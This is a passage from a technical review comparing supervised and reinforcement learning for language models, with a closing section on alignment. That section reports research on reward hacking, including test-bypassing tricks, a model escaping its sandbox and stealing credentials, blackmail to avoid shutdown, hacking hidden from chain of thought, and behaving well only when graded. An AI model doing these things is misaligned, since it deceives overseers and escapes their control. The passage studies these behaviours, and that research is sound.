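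Two models can change the same weights in different directions during training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two reinforcement learning models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one update is almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. Many different weight changes may produce a similar improvement.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the largest changes in token probabilities to low-probability tokens, which receive disproportionately large gradients. Likelihood training also takes its largest steps on unlikely tokens, so this effect isn't specific to reward. Text the model didn't generate contains more of these tokens than the model's own samples do.

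### Tracking internal features

Weights are hard to interpret, so Du and colleagues tracked the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a small number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each layer they studied, they trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and all its checkpoints, because autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features differently.

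Across 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on mathematics, the model's internal features changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten of them. The change was much larger near the output, with a maximum shift in average activation of 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. Features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps became more active, while those for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

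To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the original model's activations without changing its weights:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Used the required answer tags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed only modestly when the grader ignored formatting. The gain that the paper claims to recover by adding features, around 80%, therefore mainly reflects answers becoming easier to grade. This result doesn't show that a few features can reproduce what reinforcement learning does for reasoning.

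For reasoning, the researchers found that removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially lowered mathematical accuracy, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had little effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model sustains as it writes, which a fixed addition to its activations can't supply. This fits their finding that formatting improved early, while reasoning improved only with much longer training.

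The choice of layer probably favours formatting, because activations near the output largely determine which token comes next. The study also has no SFT run for comparison, and a model fine-tuned on well-formatted solutions might well show the same early changes.

### What weight changes reveal about the two gradients

SFT can also produce sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, made little difference. The source of the answers thus seems to matter more than whether the method uses rewards, as it did for forgetting. This is unsurprising, since SFT on a model's own correct answers closely resembles REINFORCE. However, the comparison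 relies partly on published models, whose learning rates and training lengths may differ.

A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, changing each weight by 0.1% of its typical size alters the output by about 0.1% if the changes have random signs, but by roughly 5% if they all push the output in the same direction, and a model has dozens of layers. In Verma's full fine-tune, no weight moved by more than 1% of a standard deviation, yet the score on AIME problems with extended reasoning fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the fall to changes in the embedding and output layers, which the LoRA adapter leaves untouched, but did not test this by freezing those layers in a full fine-tune.

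Sparse weight updates don't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the sparsity by using 32-bit precision, and performance didn't change. In their digit task, changes in activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.55. Two models can differ greatly in their weights and activations and still give similar probabilities to the same outputs, and those probabilities define both gradients.

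## Combining likelihood and reward training in one run

Likelihood and reward training both add up weighted score functions, so developers can compute one gradient from existing text and another from rollouts, then apply both in the same step. OpenAI did this in 2022. As Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, InstructGPT's developers added a likelihood term on pretraining text to the PPO objective, to reduce the losses on public benchmarks that came with reinforcement learning. A hybrid loss of this kind has the form

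$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the text counts. Later methods change $\alpha$ on a schedule, tie it to the randomness of the model's outputs, or learn it during training.

### Switching between demonstrations and rollouts

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues built on their unified estimator, chooses the training method separately for each problem. The model writes eight answers. If its pass rate is above a threshold, it trains on those answers with a policy gradient. Otherwise, it trains on a worked solution with SFT. For the Qwen models the threshold was zero, so they trained with SFT only when all eight answers were wrong and GRPO would have produced no gradient. For Llama the threshold was two correct answers out of eight.

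The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. LUFFY is an earlier hybrid that puts outside solutions into GRPO's groups of rollouts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 15.6% | 4.6% |
| SFT | 44.5% | 36.9% | 5.9% |
| GRPO | 43.1% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5% | | |
| LUFFY | 49.8% | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 41.9% | 18.2% |

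With up to 1,024 attempts per problem on three competitions, HPT also had the best coverage overall, and GRPO alone did worse than the methods that included SFT. Lv and colleagues suggest that the worked solutions supply knowledge the model lacks. This is consistent with the curriculum experiments, where a teacher's solutions improved results.

It is less certain that hybrid methods beat ordinary two-stage training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that software bugs or poor settings in the SFT baselines had made several hybrid methods look good. With those problems fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2% on mathematics, against 46.3% for LUFFY. SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 57.0%, 3.8 points above the best hybrid, SRFT. On tests outside the training domain, SRFT scored higher, at 62.5% to 59.9%.

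These averages aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, since even LUFFY's score differs between the two sets. But Lv and colleagues' SFT baseline is nearly eight points below the corrected one, and HPT's 52.7% is about what corrected SFT achieves without any reward. HPT's switching rule therefore probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

### One loss for every stage

Song and colleagues drop the separate reward term altogether. Since each MaxRL step is likelihood training on the model's current correct outputs, every stage of training becomes maximum likelihood on some source of examples. At step $t$ the model trains on a mixture of these sources:

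$$q_t = \sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\, q_{s,t}$$

Here $q_{s,t}$ is the distribution of prompts and answers from source $s$, and $\lambda_{s,t}$ is that source's share. An ordinary pipeline uses one source at a time, while what the paper calls *unified training* uses overlapping sources whose shares can change gradually.

In practice, every example is a sequence of tokens $z$ with a list of weights $w$, one per token:

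| Source | Weight on prompt tokens | Weight on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining text | No prompt | 1 |
| Chosen answers (SFT) | 0 | 1 |
| Correct rollouts | 0 | $1/\hat{p}$ |
| Wrong rollouts | 0 | 0 |

The sampled pass rate $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of a prompt's rollouts that are correct. If 4 of 16 are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4, and if only one is correct, it gets a weight of 16. The total weight is 16 either way, so a hard prompt counts as much as an easy one if at least one rollout is correct.

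Generators with a recent copy of the model write rollouts, attach the weights and add the results to a buffer that also holds the corpus text. Meanwhile, the trainer draws mixed batches $B$ from the buffer, minimises a single loss, and regularly sends its new parameters to the generators:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T_B} \sum_{(z, w) \in B}\; \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \log \pi_\theta(z_\ell \mid z_{<\ell})$$

The divisor $T_B$ counts all the tokens in the batch except prompts, including those in wrong rollouts.

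The unification covers reward objectives that amount to likelihood on a fixed target, such as MaxRL and REINFORCE, but PPO and GRPO may not fit once they use clipping, probability ratios and normalised advantages. The trainer also doesn't correct for old samples. In some runs, the researchers found that the newest rollouts in the buffer came from models 12 to 44 updates old, so the trainer was fitting an older model's successes, which is close to MaxRL but not identical.

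### Puzzles with a small model

To test the whole pipeline, Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text. The models had to work out who lives on which floor of a tower. A midtraining corpus of 510 million tokens contained worked solutions to puzzles with clues about, for example, "Ava's best friend" or the person on the highest floor. The puzzles used next, in reinforcement learning, combined such descriptions in ways missing from the corpus, such as the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

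Staged runs made one, two or four passes over the worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Unified runs kept all the pretraining text, added worked solutions to the last fifth of pretraining, and then added 4 to 64 of them to each batch of 512 rollouts. The most accurate staged run solved 24.5% of puzzles with 8 or 9 people, 16.9% of those with 10 or 11, and 5.6% of those with 12, a size absent from training. The best unified runs did better on all three groups.

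Accuracy before reinforcement learning predicted final accuracy poorly. The best staged run started at 1.9% on the smallest of these puzzles, higher than any unified run, but finished below the best unified run. Another staged run started at 2.1% and reached only 12.2%.

The runs in this comparison used different amounts of compute. At equal total compute, on puzzles with up to 11 people, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. For coverage, the paper's main text and appendix conflict on which approach uses compute more efficiently. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training did better on both accuracy and coverage at almost every budget.

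The unified and staged models differed most in how much they retained from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, every unified model had a loss of 2.54 on held-out pretraining text, the same as when training included no puzzles. The loss was 4.1 for the staged model that forgot least and 12.4 for the one that later solved the most puzzles. Giving all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would yield a loss of 10.8, so the second of these staged models predicted ordinary text worse than uniform guessing would. This is an extreme case, because the staged models saw only puzzles during midtraining, whereas developers normally use a varied corpus.

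In all eight configurations tested, runs that added a little pretraining text during reinforcement learning ended with a lower held-out loss than runs without it, but they usually had lower puzzle accuracy and coverage.

The researchers also compared their single loss with a hybrid that averages the text and reward losses separately and adds them with a fixed coefficient. The single loss scored best on the smallest and largest puzzles, and the hybrid often did better on those in between. Neither was consistently ahead when both used the same starting model and data. The advantage over staged training therefore seems to come mostly from mixing the data rather than from how the losses are combined.

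### Mathematics with a larger model

The second set of experiments used a model with 0.76 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary pretraining and midtraining. It then had 12,000 updates of reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Unified runs mixed in tokens from a varied 240-million-token corpus, while the staged run trained on that corpus first. SciQ is a set of science questions, and the last column gives the change in loss on held-out text like the corpus:

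| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@32 | Coding pass@1 | SciQ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 57.7% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 53.0% | +0.047 |
| Rollouts only | 24.8% | 68.9% | 20.3% | 50.2% | +0.074 |
| 0.5% corpus text | 24.3% | 68.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | −0.087 |
| 2% corpus text | 24.0% | 69.6% | 15.4% | 67.0% | −0.127 |
| 5% corpus text | 23.9% | 69.7% | 15.9% | 65.1% | −0.147 |

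Even a small share of text prevented the rise in loss and improved science scores, with little effect on mathematics. Some of the SciQ gain could come from formatting, since the grader was strict about how an answer begins. But the researchers scored MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from answer probabilities instead, and accuracy there also rose, from 37.1% with rollouts only to 40.8% with 5% text.

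Coding accuracy, by contrast, rose by almost four points with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and mixing in text removed that gain, even though about a quarter of the corpus came from code sources. At a constant 0.5% share, removing those sources raised coding accuracy from 16.5% to 18.7%, while replacing them with tested code did not help. The timing of the text also mattered. When the share started at 2% and fell to zero by the middle of the run, which kept the average at 0.5%, coding accuracy was 18.9% and SciQ accuracy was 64.3%.

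The strongest KL penalty limited the rise in loss but substantially reduced mathematical accuracy and coverage. No penalty setting matched the unified runs on mathematics, held-out loss and general knowledge together, so the penalty did not adequately replace the text. Weaker penalties did preserve coding accuracy better. The penalty applies only to rollouts on mathematics problems, so it may miss changes on other subjects. Researchers have made a similar argument about forgetting in general.

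The choice of reward weights also affected retention. In all six settings compared, MaxRL gave better mathematical coverage, while REINFORCE gave lower held-out loss and higher science scores. With 2% text, for example, SciQ accuracy was 71.7% with REINFORCE and 67.0% with MaxRL. A likely reason is that REINFORCE gives correct rollouts a weight of 1 instead of $1/\hat{p}$, so the corpus text has a larger share of the total weight.

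To study later learning, Song and colleagues trained the staged model and four unified models further with the same reinforcement learning on coding, with no text mixed in. The unified models all started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model and finished with higher accuracy. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the model trained with 5% text reached 32.7% and the staged model reached 29.8%. Two of the unified models had slightly lower coverage than the staged model on a second coding test. The comparison omits the model trained only on rollouts, so it can't separate the effect of the text from other differences between the two training systems.

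Both models are very small by current standards, and only the smaller one had text and puzzles mixed during pretraining. Most runs used a single reinforcement learning task. The researchers found no mixture that was best on every measure, and they leave open how to choose one for a larger model.

### Reward training on early checkpoints

If the stages can overlap, reward training could also start much earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT with one solution per problem and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though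 it used no worked solutions.

The results before 10 billion tokens depend on the random seed. Some seeds failed, and the researchers report the successful ones. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one had nearly identical training rewards, but the bad run hardly improved pass@1 on the test and lowered pass@32. Mathematics also made up about 20% of the pretraining text, an unusually high share.

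On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone performed worse than the two-stage pipeline at every checkpoint. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same text did not increase the gain from reward. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text did increase it and brought reinforcement learning level with SFT. This agrees with the evidence that reward training depends on prior exposure to solutions.

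Bansal and colleagues also found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They conclude that sharpening results from the SFT stage and isn't inherent in reinforcement learning.

Their results allow a simpler reading. SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially, and the two routes ended at about the same level, so reinforcement learning had much more room to improve coverage when it started from the raw checkpoint. Greater reliability alone can also raise pass@32. The experiment shows that the starting point affects whether coverage widens, but it didn't test hundreds of attempts, where some base models catch up.

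Supervised data could improve coverage more when it included varied solutions. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. However, SFT lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, whether it used one solution per problem or many, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

The researchers then combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. At each step, one optimiser computes an update from rollouts and another computes an update from worked solutions, both starting from the same parameters, and the average of the two updates is applied to the model. Each optimiser keeps its own running statistics, so the scale of one gradient doesn't distort the other's step. At every checkpoint, this method had the best pass@32 of all the methods that used one solution per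 problem, and it preserved scores outside mathematics. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

### Using text as a source of reward

A corpus can also supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting how a passage continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the next token or tokens and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight attempts at each position.

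This objective differs from ordinary next-token prediction, even though both use the same text. Suppose a passage continues with one word 60% of the time and another 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces those proportions, but expected reward is highest when it always predicts the more common word. Without the chain of thought, the method would maximise the probability of the corpus token instead of its logarithm, much as Dynamic Fine-Tuning does.

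The experiment started with a finished reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, rather than pretraining one from scratch. It trained the model on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in held-out problems, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly, and the trained model was right 23.8% of the time after reasoning. The original model was right only 1.4% of the time when it had to reason first, so much of the training may have gone into teaching it an unfamiliar task.

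The trained model was also a better starting point for RLVR, which raised its accuracy on 200 test questions from 56.3% to 58.3%, and the original model's from 51.2% to 52.7%. Continued next-token training on the same corpus cut accuracy to 10.7%, and RLVR then raised it only to 13.0%. This is a weak baseline because it mainly shows how badly a small amount of plain text training can disrupt a finished reasoning model. The method also takes much more compute, since it generates eight chains of thought for each position where cross-entropy training generates none.

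Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the right-or-wrong reward with a measure of how much a thought improves the prediction. If $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it and $c$ a sampled thought, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{\pi}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts the token without a thought. If a thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so it favours thoughts that lead to accurate probabilities over those that merely identify the likeliest token.

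RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training) has no next-token loss. It treats the reward as a constant and differentiates only the log-probabilities of the thought's tokens. JEPO's gradient has a similar reward-weighted term for the chain of thought, but it also has a likelihood term for the answer.

The comparison with predicting directly affects training less than one might expect from the formula, because RLP samples several thoughts for the same position and subtracts their average reward. The second term of the reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels. If the token has a probability of 0.2 without a thought, and two thoughts give it 0.10 and 0.15, both thoughts have negative rewards, but training still reinforces the second. The updates favour the better thoughts in the group but don't directly favour predicting without one.

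The researchers applied RLP to one randomly chosen token per document. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of input and a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 250 million. The table gives overall averages on mathematics and science tests:

| Model and training | Before post-training | After SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| With further next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
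| With RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron 12B, 20 trillion tokens | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron 12B, 19.8 trillion tokens, then RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

RLP's advantage holds at equal compute, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, while next-token training with the same compute covered 6 billion tokens and averaged 38.0%. RLP also beat the method of Dong and colleagues at equal compute, by 42.9% to 35.7%. The graded reward may explain this, because it can rank thoughts even when none of them leads to the right token, which will often be the case for a small base model that reasons poorly.

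Post-training removed much of RLP's lead, especially for Nemotron, where it fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. A large part of the early gain may therefore have come from learning to reason before answering, which SFT and RLVR also teach. On science questions with sampled answers, the Nemotron model with RLP scored slightly lower than the one without it, 64.8% compared with 66.9%. The smaller model kept more of its lead, 3.2 of 5.7 points, and was ahead in both subjects.

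## What the comparison implies for alignment

*Alignment* is the effort to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Researchers have drawn opposite expectations about alignment from the comparison of gradients. Some stress that reward only reweights outputs the model already produces, so post-training selects among behaviours and characters learned from text. Others stress that repeated reweighting moves a model towards whatever scores best, including outputs that nobody intended and people would rarely write.

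### Reward as a weight and reward as a goal

In a policy-gradient update, the reward is only a number that multiplies a score function. If a careful grader and a careless one give the same rewards to the same rollouts, training changes the model in the same way with either grader.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, builds on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the computations that led to it. It need not become the agent's goal, he argues, though textbooks often describe reinforcement learning agents as trying to maximise reward. In one example, a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the reward strengthens the routines for recognising and picking up rubbish.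 The robot may later learn what the button does, but no past reward has reinforced a plan to press it.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. It therefore need not produce agents that pursue reward, despite the common reply that selecting for high reward must do so. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Turner draws a similar lesson for losses. Pretraining lowers cross-entropy, but it doesn't follow that a base model aims for low cross-entropy.

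The gradient supports the claim that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but not Turner's further prediction that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal. The robot argument assumes that the robot had no thoughts about the button when training began. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and test suites, so some of its first rollouts may include reasoning about how a grader will mark them. If those rollouts score well, training reinforces that reasoning along with everything else in them. Turner acknowledges that the essay doesn't analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

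### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, make a detailed case for continuity between pretraining and post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network has to model beliefs, aims and habits to predict text by and about people, so pretraining gives it a large repertoire of characters, or *personas*. In their account, post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

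This view helps explain why narrow training can have broad effects. In experiments on *emergent misalignment*, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who plants security holes unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. When the prompts asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had this effect. Researchers call this remedy *inoculation prompting*. In the shared gradient, $y$ and its weight stay the same and only $x$ changes, yet the model generalises differently.

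Studies of internal features support the same conclusion. Features that researchers find in a base model usually carry over to the post-trained version. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

The strictest version of the view treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking, much like the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it strongly disprefers. When heads meant the preferred task, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, the base model usually gave each about 50%. Post-training had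 therefore changed predictions outside the Assistant's own lines, which refining a single character would not obviously do.

Much of the evidence also comes from training on fixed examples, so it is better evidence about likelihood training than about long runs of reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues note that networks with random initial weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from reward, without any human games. Reward can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a human character. They expect the case for continuity to weaken if post-training grows enormously, although their model seemed to predict behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

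They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a network rewarded for keeping users engaged learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would aim to keep users engaged, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did.

### Drift towards a faulty reward

Likelihood training on a fixed corpus stops changing the model once it matches the data, but reward training without a penalty is not tied to human text in this way and keeps reinforcing whatever scores above average. In *reward hacking*, outputs score well because of a flaw in the reward, as when a program makes its tests pass without solving the problem.

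In the formula for two competing strategies, the spread of reward hacking depends on the size of the grader's flaw and the length of the run. Suppose that a model works honestly in 95% of its attempts, with an 80% success rate, and hacks in the other 5%, using any method that might satisfy the grader. Developers keep the successful attempts, fit the model to them and repeat. If every problem has a flaw that makes hacking always succeed, hacking becomes as common as honest work after about 13 rounds. If only one problem in ten has such a flaw, and both strategies do equally well on the rest, it takes about 120 rounds. With no flaws, the proportions stay the same.

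A model also has to find a hack before reward can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under many kinds of reinforcement learning, unless the prompts told them to look for hacks. By contrast, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that in four games deliberately designed with exploits, models often discovered the exploits without instruction.

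In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, on how learning to hack its reward affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design and report a replication on open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learns about several hacks, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents such as news articles and research papers. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks work. One hack creates an object that counts as equal to anything, another exits with a success code before the tests run, and a third alters the test report. Researchers then test the model for misalignment in unrelated situations.

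Anthropic's models became misaligned on these tests after they learned to hack. The replication, which used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, gave less consistent results. The table shows misalignment rates for the runs that learned to hack after training on the documents:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
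| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from a single test. The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents alone. In control runs, Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks and kept everything else the same. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the result for the smaller model was less certain because its control also became more misaligned.

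The misalignment is hard to attribute to reward alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that the documents by themselves didn't increase misalignment, but in the replication the documents increased it in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could lead a model to hack while its chain of thought described an honest attempt. They saw more misalignment without the penalty, when the model reasoned openly about the hack. Keeping a model's text close to the reference model's can therefore make hacking harder to notice without preventing it.

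In a later Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

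The model's written reasoning during these actions expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. But the model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no misaligned way to earn a high score, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Ordinary behavioural tests would therefore have missed most of the problem.

This result counts against Turner's prediction, but not against the mechanism. Reasoning about the grader led to reward, so training strengthened that reasoning, and it carried over to new situations. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. The experiment doesn't establish whether reward created this disposition or selected one already learned in pretraining, since pretraining text includes many discussions of AI systems that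 pursue reward.

Reward training can also reduce misaligned behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. In the most serious one, the model repeatedly dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no single cause of this biased reasoning. The rate of such reasoning didn't rise over its reinforcement learning runs, and it fell when Anthropic added more alignment environments. The effect of reinforcement learning thus depended on what the environments rewarded.

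### Shaping values through text

If post-training draws on characters from the corpus, developers can try to change the corpus. Korbak and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their most effective method was to train on text labelled with its score and then ask the model for high-scoring text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to larger models in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Their model learned to produce tags marking good and bad passages, and developers can use these tags to steer its output. They also rewrote some harmful text to add better behaviour or commentary. According to *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post about the two papers, both found that such data worked better in pretraining than in later fine-tuning.

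*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how text about AI affects 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

In constructed dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat. The paper suggests that in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on expectations of AI behaviour learned in pretraining. In one test, misaligned behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

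They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness.

Another of their experiments compared selecting actions with teaching reasons. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, filtered to those in which the assistant refused to do something unethical in scenarios like those in the test. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The first filter checked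 only what the assistant did, as a simple reward might, so it gave a refusal the same weight whether the reasons for it were good or bad.

The training text didn't have to resemble the test. With only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, the model did as well as with 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. Training on the conversations also led to better results on a broader assessment of alignment.

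Text can have harmful effects in the same way. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers found that training models on documents about reward hacking changed how often the models did it. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

### The debate over imitation and reward

*The Best Way to Align an LLM* draws a much stronger conclusion from this line of work, proposing that *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers chose, may now be basically solved. It argues that reinforcement learning is inherently adversarial because it trains the model to find any output that the grader overrates, whereas likelihood training creates no such incentive. If 99% of the training examples are good and 1% are bad, a capable model should produce good and bad behaviour in about those proportions, at least in situations like those in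 the data.

The optima of likelihood training and reward training differ in how often they produce bad outputs that a flawed grader favors. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and that the grader gives them a reward of 1.1 while good outputs get 1. Likelihood training on data with the same mixture leaves the bad share at 1%. With a KL penalty, the optimum for reward training has 2.7% bad outputs at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.01$. Without a penalty, all outputs are bad at the optimum.

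Pretraining avoids reinforcing a model's own exploits because its data is fixed, not because it uses a likelihood loss. Rejection sampling uses the same loss, but if its check passes exploits, each round of sampling and training can make them more common, as in reinforcement learning. Developers who use a model to write and filter its successor's training text could create a similar but slower loop.

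Matching the data may also not be good enough. The post suggests that developers could build reliable systems from models that behave well only 90% of the time, for instance by majority vote. If three copies made independent errors, the majority would behave badly only 2.8% of the time. But copies of one model probably share many errors, and a vote doesn't help when they all fail on the same prompt. The post also concedes that imitation leaves behaviour poorly defined in situations far from the training data, which is where Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from.

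The larger practical difficulty is that developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, whatever they use for alignment. A model with well-chosen pretraining data will still go through long runs on coding and agent tasks, some with faulty graders. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. The checkpoint that Qi and colleagues started from behaved well in their security tests, but it behaved worse after training on hackable environments.

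Rewards carry little information compared with text, but this is not reassuring, because a small change to a model can have large effects. Picking one character out of a thousand that a model can already imitate takes only about ten bits, and training just 13 parameters substantially changed a model's accuracy on arithmetic. A change of goal could be equally small and have much larger consequences.

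The shared form of the gradients means that a model does not necessarily want reward just because training maximised it. It also means that rewards can directly reinforce only what the model samples, so pretraining text has a large influence on early post-training. But the update weights the score function in the same way for an honest attempt and an attempt to please the grader, and nothing in the formula favours the honest one. Whether a model keeps a character learned from text depends on how common that character's behaviour is at the start of post-training, how often the reward favours something else, and how long post-training continues.

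The order of the training stages may matter too. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that alignment training on a model that already seeks reward might only change its beliefs about what graders want. The model could learn to behave well whenever it expects to be graded, and that behavior might not carry over to use without a clear grader.
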